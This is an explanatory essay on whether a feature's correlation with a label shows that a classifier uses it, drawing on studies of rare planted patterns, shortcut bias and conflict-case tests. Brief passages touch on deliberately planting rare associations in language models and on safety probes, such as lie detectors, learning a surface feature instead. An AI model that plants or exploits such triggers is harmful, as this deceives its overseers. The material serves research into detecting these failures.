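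An analyst who suspected this word in advance and tested nothing else would need only six occurrences. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only about one occurrence to that requirement. But the requirement limits only what an analyst can establish by counting, and a learning algorithm can adjust a weight without meeting it.

### Importance on average and for one input

Measures taken from the trained classifier can also miss a rare feature. If we shuffle "unwatchable" among the reviews, at most 0.2% of them gain or lose the word. Accuracy therefore can't fall by more than 0.2 percentage points, even if the classifier labels every review containing the word as negative regardless of the rest of the text.

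*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) scores a feature's importance for a single input by replacing its value with values that are plausible given the other features, then averaging the resulting changes in the output. Suppose a word appears in one review in 1,000, independently of the other words, and moves a classifier's output from 0 to 1. If we square the changes before averaging them, the word's score is 0.999 for a review that contains it and 0.001 for one that doesn't, and the average over all reviews is about 0.002. A word that appears in half of the reviews and always moves the output by 0.063 has the same average. Wang and colleagues make the general point that different patterns of importance can have the same average. In their data on bicycle hire, the importance of temperature and humidity changes over the day, which a single score for each can't show.

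*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for sets of features. A set's relevance to one input is the probability that the classifier gives the same class to a random input that shares those feature values. The set's global relevance is the average of this probability over inputs. For example, income alone might explain the decision on one loan applicant but still have low global relevance, because other applicants' results depend on combinations of features.

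*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Complete Surgical Cytoreduction* describes a model that predicts whether surgeons can remove all visible tumour from patients with advanced ovarian cancer. The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features. The blood marker CA-125 was not among the six most important features on average, but in several patients a high value strongly shifted the prediction towards incomplete removal.

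Scores for single inputs can also mislead. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) argues that local Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, don't reliably identify the features that matter locally, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. The CA-125 result is therefore suggestive, and changing the marker in those patients' records would be a more direct test. The *LUCID* score can also be zero for a feature the model relies on. In the earlier example of two identical features, $x_1$ scores zero because its only plausible value given $x_2$ is the one it already has.

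### Networks that learn from three examples

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how rare a feature can be before a neural network stops learning it. They used three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion (clothes) and CIFAR10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). Each has ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They chose a class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to some of its training images. Some patterns were small marks, while the strongest was random noise over the whole image. They trained a simple network with two hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion, and a ResNet20, a type of network designed for images, on CIFAR10.

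They added the pattern to each test image and checked whether the predicted probability of the chosen class rose by more than 10 percentage points. They call the share of test images where it did the "spurious score". Because the score is based on changing the input, it measures the classifier's reliance on the pattern. With the strong noise pattern, the score rose significantly by the time three training images contained the pattern, in all three datasets and for both classes they tried in each. In some cases one image was enough.

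By the formula above, a pattern in three of 60,000 images, all from a class that makes up a tenth of the data, has a correlation of about 0.02 with that class. The binomial test requires fewer occurrences here than with two balanced labels, because a pattern falls into a given class by chance only a tenth of the time. With 20,000 candidates, six occurrences would be enough to pass the test, but the network needed only three.

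Ordinary accuracy gave no warning. Among all the MNIST networks, whatever their pattern and number of planted images, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3%.

The three-image result doesn't hold for every pattern or network. Patterns that changed the images more scored higher, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 depending on the dataset. The simple networks learned a small mark from fewer than 100 examples, but ResNets and VGG16, another image network, did not learn it. The score also counts increases in probability too small to change the predicted class. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to drop more clearly at around 10 to 100 planted examples. Even networks trained without planted images lost some accuracy when the pattern appeared, so only the loss beyond theirs is evidence of learning.

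Yang and colleagues also tested natural features, using photographs of objects in settings such as autumn, water and grass. They removed one setting from the training data and put back a few photographs of it, all showing the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs (less than 0.02% of the data) significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind of object. The mistake was probably easier to learn because the training data showed no other objects in that setting, and a few counterexamples might have prevented it.

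One partial remedy is to penalize large weights during training, known as weight decay. In the linear example with "unwatchable", a penalty of strength $\lambda$ changes the slope to

$$\frac{p(r-q)}{p(1-p)+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.001$, the weight of the rare word falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the weight of a word in half of the reviews hardly changes. Yang and colleagues found that weight decay also reduced the spurious score in their networks, as did adding random noise to the inputs, but neither eliminated the effect.

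Deleting the planted images after training was less successful. The spurious scores stayed about the same after the researchers continued training on the remaining data for as long as they had originally trained. The cleaned dataset would contain no examples of the pattern, so there would be no correlation to compute, but the classifier would still respond to the pattern.

### The same correlation with opposite results

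Later work has shown that a network's reliance on a rare feature depends less on how many training examples contain it than on which ones do. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, first trained a network on CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by its error on each early in training. They then drew a line through the centre of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network in each case. To test whether the network relied on the line, they drew it on test images of a different class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

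Almost none of the test images changed class when the line was on the easiest images, but almost all of them did when it was on the hardest. The correlation between the line and the label was about 0.13 in both datasets, since it depends only on the counts. A likely explanation is that the network can classify an easy image from its contents, so the line does little to reduce the remaining error, while on a hard image it reduces the error a great deal.

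The same pattern appeared in a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into men and women. In the training data, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did, and the classifier often mistook women with glasses for men. Removing the hardest tenth of the photographs of men with glasses greatly improved its accuracy on these women. Removing as many as 97% of the photographs of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement. The classifier still relied on glasses, even though removing 97% of these photographs cuts the correlation between glasses and the label to roughly a sixth of its original value.

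Reliance on a rare feature can also change during training, even though the data stay the same. When the line was on easy images, Mulchandani and Kim's network used it in the first half of training and then stopped. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) describes a more complicated pattern in networks that learned a regular curve with exceptions. When the exceptions made up 2.5% of the training data, the predictions first moved towards them, then back towards the regular curve, and finally towards the exceptions again. When they made up 40%, the reversal almost disappeared. This was a curve-fitting task, so classifiers may behave differently, but checking a half-trained model could give the wrong answer about what the finished model uses.

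People can also plant rare associations on purpose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that the number of samples needed to influence a language model does not grow with the model's size.

### Many weak features

A feature can also have a low correlation because it is common but only slightly informative. Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, prove that a classifier can be very accurate even when its useful features are all only slightly informative and most of its features are noise.

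The setup has two equally common classes and $N$ yes/no features, of which $K$ are relevant. Each relevant feature matches the label with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is small, or with probability $\tfrac12-\gamma$ if it points the other way. Each irrelevant feature is a fair coin flip. Among examples with the same label, the features are independent of one another.

The classifier is a majority vote. If $n$ features vote, of which $k$ are relevant and count in the right direction while the rest are irrelevant, the expected share of correct votes is $\tfrac12+\gamma k/n$. The vote goes wrong only if the actual share falls short of this by at least $\gamma k/n$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent variables strays from its expected value, then gives

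$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{2\gamma^2k^2}{n}\right).$$

The exponent squares the number of relevant features, $k$, but not the total number, $n$. The error therefore goes to zero if $k$ grows faster than the square root of $n$, even when nearly all the voting features are irrelevant.

In practice, the learning algorithm has to choose the voters from training data. Helmbold and Long simulated 100,000 features, of which 1,000 were relevant with $\gamma=0.1$, and only 100 training examples. Their algorithm let a feature vote if it matched the label often enough in training, after reversing features that mostly disagreed with it. We can calculate roughly what to expect from different thresholds:

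| Matches required in 100 training examples | Relevant features in the vote | Irrelevant features in the vote | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 990 | 91,100 | 74% |
| 60 | 543 | 5,630 | 92% |
| 64 | 239 | 657 | 95% |
| 70 | 25 | 8 | 81% |

The best of these votes uses nearly three irrelevant features for every relevant one. The strictest threshold selects a much smaller share of irrelevant features, but the resulting classifier performs much worse. The simulations followed the same pattern. Accuracy was above 90%, and the best vote used far more features than there were training examples.

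No one could say with confidence which of the 239 features are relevant. A typical relevant feature matches the label in 60 of the 100 examples, but about 5,600 irrelevant features do at least as well by luck. To pass a Bonferroni-corrected test with 100,000 candidates, a feature would need 76 matches. On average, only about one relevant feature would pass in every two datasets of this size. The vote succeeds without identifying the relevant features because they collectively favor the right answer, while the irrelevant ones mostly cancel out.

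The main theorem compares algorithms that admit many features with algorithms that are more selective. With a number of training examples proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, the error of the inclusive vote is at most about $\exp(-\gamma^2K^2/N)$. This holds even if every feature votes, so $K$ and $\gamma$ need not be known. An algorithm counts as selective here if, on average, at least a share $\lambda$ of the features it uses are relevant, whether or not it uses a vote. Helmbold and Long construct a sequence of problems in which $\gamma$ shrinks while $K$ and $N/K$ grow. The inclusive vote's error goes to zero, but the error of any selective algorithm stays at or above $\lambda/4$ in the limit, which is 12.5% if half of its features are relevant. The selective algorithm must require such strong evidence for each feature that it keeps too few relevant ones.

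In the parity experiment, by contrast, removing the irrelevant bits helped because the relevant bits were useful only in combination. Here each relevant feature helps by itself, so a classifier can tolerate some irrelevant features in order to keep all the relevant ones.

Helmbold and Long count a feature as part of a classifier if the classifier relies on it. By this standard, the vote with a threshold of 64 relies on each irrelevant feature as much as on each relevant one, because every feature has one vote. Changing any single feature flips the class of fewer than 1% of inputs. Shuffling all 657 irrelevant features changes about 9% of the predictions, but the average accuracy stays the same because these features are random both before and after shuffling. Shuffling all 239 relevant features reduces accuracy to 50%.

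The result of a correlation check on this classifier depends on which data the analyst uses. In the 100 training examples, every feature in the vote has a correlation of at least about 0.28 with the label, ignoring sign, because the algorithm selected features for their correlation. In a large new dataset, the relevant features have a correlation of 0.2 and the irrelevant ones have a correlation of zero. An analyst with only the new data might conclude that the classifier doesn't use 657 irrelevant features, when it uses them in every prediction.

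How often real problems resemble this one depends mostly on the independence assumption. A large group of irrelevant features that always agree could outweigh the relevant ones. Helmbold and Long show that a weaker version of the error bound still holds if each feature depends on at most $r$ others, with the exponent divided by $r+1$. They also cite a study of gene activity in which the most accurate classifier used well over 1,000 genes and was trained on only a few dozen examples, though nobody knows how many of those genes were irrelevant.

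## Can a classifier ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly?

A classifier can ignore a perfect predictor if another feature predicts the label equally well, as in the earlier example of two identical yes/no features. Which feature it uses depends on the training algorithm, the network and how each feature appears in the input. Both features have a correlation of 1 with the label, so we can't tell from the correlation which one the classifier will use.

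### Training on the diagonal

Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates computer code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training examples, class X | held out |
| **English** | held out | training examples, class Y |

The training examples lie on the diagonal of this grid. The other two cells contain conflict cases, in which language points to one class and content to the other. Four simple rules fit the training examples perfectly, and the conflict cases tell them apart:

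| Rule | Spanish prose | English code |
|---|---|---|
| X if the text is Spanish | X | Y |
| X if the text is code | Y | X |
| X if the text is both Spanish and code | Y | Y |
| X if the text is Spanish or code | X | X |

A classifier ignores content if it follows the first rule and language if it follows the second. The last two rules use both features.

Testing on conflict cases is similar to intervening on the input. Spanish prose differs from Spanish code in content but not in language, so a classifier that puts both in class X has not responded to the change in content. The test only approximates an intervention because the passages also differ in wording, length and punctuation.

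### A contest among 37 features

In August 2026, a researcher used this design to compare 37 yes/no features of text. Some were surface features, such as all capitals, a planted emoji or "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Others concerned style, such as confident or hedged wording, or content, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 allowed a full grid. Each of these can be correlated in two ways (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), which makes 1,326 contests.

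The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. Each classifier was either a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, or a probe on that model. Fine-tuning continued to train all of the model's weights until it answered "X" or "Y" correctly after each passage. A probe is a small linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged. The main probe used activations averaged over the passage.

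The researcher scored each contest between features A and B by averaging the classifier's log-odds for A's class over B's class across the two held-out cells. A positive score $d_{AB}$ means that the classifier followed A. A score of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1, and decisive contests routinely had scores of 5 to 20 in either direction. Averaging could hide a rule that uses both features, since +5 in one cell and −5 in the other would cancel out, but the median gap between the two cells was only 1.3.

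The main finding was that one number per feature, its "strength", predicts most of the results:

$$d_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B.$$

Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. The researcher tested this by fitting the strengths to all pairs except one and predicting the remaining pair.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in held-out pairs ($R^2$) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
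| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

These figures show that the winners follow a fairly consistent ranking, even though every feature correlated perfectly with the label. They don't show that anyone could predict the strength of a new feature, because each feature in a held-out pair still appeared in dozens of other contests, which determined its strength. The ranking was similar in four other language models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation with them was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

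Language and leetspeak, which affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. When lying competed with emotional tone, the fine-tuned classifier put an unemotional passage in the "not emotional" class at odds of about 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false. Someone who trained a lie detector on data where the lies were also emotional could therefore get an emotion detector. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all of these safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness, but most remained weak.

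### Why the probe follows the stronger feature

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Let $a$ be the change in the average activations when feature A switches from its class Y value to its class X value, and let $b$ be the same for feature B. If these changes simply add up, the centres of the two training classes are

$$m+\tfrac12(a+b)\quad\text{and}\quad m-\tfrac12(a+b),$$

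where $m$ is the midpoint. A linear probe therefore scores a passage by how far its activations lie from $m$ in the direction $a+b$. A conflict case with A's value from class X and B's value from class Y has its centre at $m+\tfrac12(a-b)$, so its score is

$$(a+b)\cdot\tfrac12(a-b)=\tfrac12\left(|a|^2-|b|^2\right).$$

The probe classifies by whichever feature moves the activations further, and its margin is the difference between the two features' strengths. This is exact for a classifier that picks the nearest class centre and approximate for the probes in the experiment.

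Activations predicted the results of fine-tuning less well, and the rankings for fine-tuning and probes correlated at only 0.63. Fine-tuning gave more weight to planted words and symbols than their effect on the average activations would suggest. The researcher could not determine why, but suspected that a fine-tuned model can pick out a mark that appears once, while averaging over the passage dilutes it. So the training method can change which feature the classifier uses, even with the same data and underlying model.

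Fine-tuning and probes also responded differently to instructions. When the prompt named the feature to classify by, the fine-tuned classifiers shifted towards that feature in the large majority of cases, though they shifted away from some of the strongest features when those were named. The probes barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage in the model's input. Making the weaker feature more intense, such as by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, shifted the fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 on average and the probes by 0.22.

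Reversing the correlation sometimes changed which feature the model learned. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversal also changed whether the model learned sycophancy or hedging. The calculation above predicts no such effect for probes, since replacing $b$ with $-b$ leaves $|b|^2$ unchanged, and the effect indeed occurred almost exclusively with fine-tuning. No one has a good explanation for it yet, but it shows that assigning each feature a single strength is an approximation.

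Results were even less stable when the features were closely matched. About 40% of those fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every held-out input the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier used.

An AI system ran most of the experiments, which a human had designed, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%. The researcher worried most about the generated passages, which had received only spot checks. The language model might have added some unintended property to the text along with a feature, and the feature might have won because of that property, which could change the ranking. Passage length and topic, at least, predicted the winner no better than chance.

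### Simplicity bias

Researchers had known for years that networks favour some predictive features over others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

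Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. Shuffling the simple feature among the examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features had no effect. This was still true with 249 banded features and a single simple one. The networks could learn the banded features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

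The same thing happened with images. Each example had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks classified these pairs perfectly using only the digit. Replacing the photographs made no difference, even though a network trained only on the photographs was right 95.4% of the time.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts the label better. The networks used only the simple feature, and reached about 95% accuracy on test data, even when that feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly and each banded feature could classify all of them. Averaging several networks or training them to resist small input changes designed to cause errors did not make them use the complex features. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network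 with one hidden layer. After a few training steps, its weights on the simple feature are larger than those on a three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

These datasets are unusually clean, so they show how far the bias can go, but not how strong it usually is. Training or analysing the networks differently may also change the result, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photographs in the same task.

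Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a trade-off between two costs: the length of a description of the rule, and the length of a list of corrections for the labels it doesn't predict. As an illustration, suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the simple rule costs about 0.286 bits per example, so the complex rule becomes cheaper overall once there are more than

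$$\frac{1000-100}{0.286}\approx3{,}150$$

examples. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the order this account predicts as the training data grew. But if the simple rule is also always right, there is nothing to correct, and the complex rule stays more expensive however much data there is. On this account, collecting more data of the same kind would never make a learner switch to the complex feature.

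### Predictivity and availability

Features can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of shapes with different colours and textures, and tested how well a linear decoder could read each property from an untrained network's activations. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on data in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape became harder to read from some layers of one network, AlexNet, than it had been before training.

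They also built 32-bit inputs with an easy feature in one half and a feature that requires computing an XOR in the other. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. With balanced classes, these rates correspond to correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, so ranking the features by correlation would have given the wrong order.

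Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden quantities, a "core" feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often or equally often. They increased the shortcut's availability by multiplying its contribution to the input. Because the features were correlated with each other, even an optimal classifier might use the shortcut to some extent. They therefore defined

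$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

where reliance compares how closely the classifier's decisions agree with the shortcut and with the core feature, over a grid that includes conflict cases.

Networks with one or more nonlinear hidden layers had a clear bias towards the more available feature, even when it was less predictive, and the bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little bias. In a simplified theory of a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, the network favors the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ grows with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04. The network would therefore favor the weaker predictor once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one.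 The theory assumes very little variation within each class, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The bias also appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Removing colour or patches from the background, or making the bird larger, improved accuracy on these images.

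Recent theoretical work examines when this preference arises and whether it lasts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network learning XOR from data that also contain a simpler, linear shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on clustered data in which most clusters share a shortcut. They break the network's output into independent components. The remaining error in a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. Components aligned with large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

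The preference can remain after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, at distance 1 from the origin, and every cluster has variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, the final weight on the direction of a cluster containing a share $\pi$ of the data is, ignoring its sign,

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}.$$

Suppose two clusters that fit the shortcut each contain 45% of the data, and two that conflict with it each contain 5%. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, the weights are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones. With $\sigma^2=0.001$, they are about 1.00 and 0.98. The difference in weights therefore depends on variation within the clusters, which Hermann and colleagues assumed to be small in their theory. This assumption partly explains why they found no bias in linear networks. The other reason is that they changed a feature's scale, while Lim and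 colleagues changed how many examples contain it.

Lim and colleagues also tested the explanation that networks favour shortcuts because training maximizes the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. A strong penalty against large outputs stops training from maximizing the margin, but they proved that the linear network then has the same boundary as one trained with squared error, which still favours the shortcut. In experiments with ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and photographs of celebrities, the shortcut was more available than the true label. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, and so selected labels that the network found easy to learn.

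But a classifier doesn't always use a shortcut that is strongly associated with the label. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained networks to predict one variable from data in which a second, related variable offered a shortcut. When the correct boundary was a straight line, the networks learned it even though only 1% of the examples broke the relationship, provided those examples had their own training batches. When the correct boundary was complicated, larger networks used the shortcut less than smaller ones. When the classes overlapped, so that no boundary was perfect, larger networks tended to use the shortcut more if examples that broke the relationship were scarce.

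### Clues that a full-input model may not need

Language datasets offer a more realistic test. The hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI often contain clues to the label, but the premise also predicts the label when read together with the hypothesis, so the two sources of information are partly redundant. Some researchers nevertheless concluded that models trained on the whole input rely on the clues and ignore the premise.

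Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa on SNLI. The model was right 70% of the time with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They selected examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, since these were the most likely to contain clues to the label. Then they rewrote the premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." It contradicted the original premise, in which she was walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed from it.

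They wrote 50 such examples for each change of label. The full-input model, without further training, had the following accuracy:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its original answer, which was now wrong. A word-counting model given both sentences was right on only 16% of the edited examples, so simple word clues in the new premises can't explain the result. The full-input model was also right about 75% of the time on another 300 examples from a related task, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

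The 42% is a serious exception. The model may have been following clues for "neutral" in those hypotheses, or it may have failed to recognise that the new premise was sufficient. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also shows that the model uses the premise, but not that it ignores the clues. A model can use both, and in a few examples it stayed confident in the old label, which suggests that strong clues sometimes outweighed the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude only that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs" that a model might be ignoring the context.

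Clues in real datasets have exceptions, unlike the perfectly redundant features in the 2 × 2 grid, so some conflict cases already exist. Ravuru and Srivastava use them as a first screen before editing any text. They check whether the model predicts the label a clue suggests more often for training examples that contain the clue but have a different label than for examples without the clue. This takes little effort, but a model that has memorised its training labels could pass the screen and still follow the clue in new text.

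### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing one part of an input with the same part of a random other example. After the swap, the correct prediction should be a default label, which is "neutral" for two unrelated sentences and "no answer" for a question about an unrelated passage. They define a model's attentiveness as the percentage of its predictions that change after the swap, excluding inputs for which it had already predicted the default label.

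The method depends on random pairs being unrelated. In hand checks of 50 random pairs per dataset, 92% to 100% were unrelated in the ten datasets used. SNLI was excluded because only 70% of its random pairs were neutral. Its premises are captions of similar photographs, so two random sentences often seem to describe the same man or woman.

The attentiveness of twelve fine-tuned language models ranged from 46.9% to 81.8% on MNLI and from 97.6% to 99.5% on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages. The least attentive model on MNLI kept its answer more than half the time when it received an unrelated premise. Yet models trained on partial inputs beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer by 32 to 71 percentage points on the reading comprehension datasets, and by only roughly 20 to 30 on MNLI. Someone who used these gaps to guess which models ignored part of the input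 would have suspected the wrong ones. Small gaps were more informative, since nearly all the models were highly attentive when the gap was below 10 points.

Attentiveness can also change without a matching change in accuracy. GPT-3 changed its answer for 92.9% of the swapped MNLI pairs with no worked examples in its prompt, but for only 62.0% with three per label, although the examples improved its accuracy. Adding swapped pairs to the training data of another model, T5-large, raised its attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

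A high score doesn't prove that a model processes both sentences properly. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could score well by checking whether the two sentences share words, since random pairs rarely do. The 99.7% score is also less impressive than it looks, because the model had trained on the same kind of pair that the test uses.

### Faces that correlate and classifiers that don't

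In a study of face photographs, classifiers ignored some features that correlated with their labels and used others that did not. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) examined 40 classifiers for attributes such as "smiling", "male" and "big nose". All 40 shared one network except for the final layer.

To find out what a classifier responds to, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They changed the code step by step in the direction that lowered the classifier's output, usually until it had fallen by 0.6, and reconstructed the image. The result is a plausible face that no longer looks, to that classifier, as if it has the attribute. They then gave the original and altered faces to a different classifier and computed

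$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\text{change in the other classifier's output}}{\text{change in the first classifier's output}}.$$

A value near 1 means the alteration affected both classifiers equally, and a value near 0 means it hardly affected the other one. Cohen and colleagues averaged this value over 400 images per attribute.

"Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but the relative change was low, meaning that removing what one classifier responded to left the other mostly unaffected. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in both, but the relative change was high. An auditor who used the label correlations would have suspected the first pair and overlooked the second.

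As a check, they built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of the "arched eyebrows" classifier to the original. For the face they show, the relative change in "arched eyebrows" rose from 0.01 to 0.97, so the method can detect a deliberately added dependence. Its results for the ordinary classifiers are harder to interpret. The autoencoder may alter several parts of the face at once, and the test measures what two classifiers have in common instead of changing one attribute while the rest of the face stays fixed. A high relative change between "pointy nose" and "smiling" could mean that the nose classifier uses the smile, or that both classifiers respond to something else, such as the shape of the cheeks.

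## When does a correlation support the claim, and what test completes it?

A correlation between a feature and the label is good evidence that a classifier uses the feature if the other features meet certain conditions. Two of these conditions have short proofs. Some learning algorithms choose features by their association with the label, which makes the correlation more informative. But real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so most claims about a classifier also need a test of the classifier itself.

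### Features that are independent given the label

Suppose that the features are independent of one another among examples with the same label, and that every value of every feature occurs with both labels. Naive Bayes, one of the learning algorithms that Kohavi and John tested, assumes this independence and multiplies one probability per feature:

$$P(Y=y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(Y=y)\prod_i P(x_i\mid Y=y).$$

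Dividing the formula for $Y=1$ by the formula for $Y=0$ and taking logarithms gives the optimal log-odds, which is the score that the best possible classifier would compute:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}+\sum_i t_i(x_i),\qquad t_i(x_i)=\log\frac{P(x_i\mid Y=1)}{P(x_i\mid Y=0)}.$$

Changing feature $i$ affects only its own term, $t_i$. If the feature has no association with the label, the two probabilities in $t_i$ are equal for every value, so the term is always zero. Conversely, suppose $t_i$ always equals some constant $c$. Then $P(x_i\mid Y=1)=e^c\,P(x_i\mid Y=0)$ for every value of the feature. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so $c$ must be zero, and the feature has no association with the label. The optimal score therefore depends on a feature if and only if the feature is associated with the label.

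For example, let label 1 mean "negative review", and suppose that "dull" appears in 20% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, while "camera" appears in 10% of both. The term for "dull" is $\log 4\approx1.39$ when the word is present and about −0.17 when it is absent. The term for "camera" is zero either way.

A trained classifier is never exactly optimal. If its log-odds are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal ones on every input, changing a feature moves its score by the change in $t_i$, give or take $2\varepsilon$. It must therefore rely on any feature whose term varies by more than $2\varepsilon$, and a feature with no association can't move its score by more than $2\varepsilon$. High accuracy does not guarantee that the log-odds are this close to optimal. Helmbold and Long's majority vote was about 95% accurate on features that were independent given the label, but it used 657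 irrelevant features. An optimal classifier with all 1,000 relevant features would almost never be wrong, so the vote was far from optimal.

XOR, suppressors and duplicates all break the condition. In XOR, the two bits always differ when the label is 1 and always match when it is 0, so within each class one bit determines the other. In the earlier suppressor example, the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Adding up a separate term for each feature would give a score of $2.5X_1$, with no contribution from feature 2, but the optimal log-odds are about $6.9X_1-7.0X_2$.

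Duplicate features cause double counting. Suppose two identical features both match the label 90% of the time and the classes are equally common. The correct odds are 9 to 1, but adding a term for each copy gives 81 to 1. A classifier can get the correct odds from either copy and ignore the other, although both are associated with the label. If the copies match the label perfectly, they are independent within each class because each is constant there, but the terms are infinite because each value occurs with only one label.

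An analyst can look for dependence between features within each class, but checking pairs is not enough. If the label is the parity of three bits, any two of the bits are independent given the label, but all three together are not. Features in text and images are almost never independent within a class, because neighbouring words and pixels depend on one another.

### When all the other features are uninformative

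The second condition concerns the features other than the one under suspicion. Let $A$ be the suspected feature and $R$ all the others, and suppose that $R$ as a whole is independent of the label. A classifier that does not rely on $A$ computes its output from $R$ alone, as some function $g(R)$. This output is then independent of the label too, so its accuracy is

$$P(g(R)=Y)=\sum_y P(g(R)=y)\,P(Y=y)\le\max_y P(Y=y).$$

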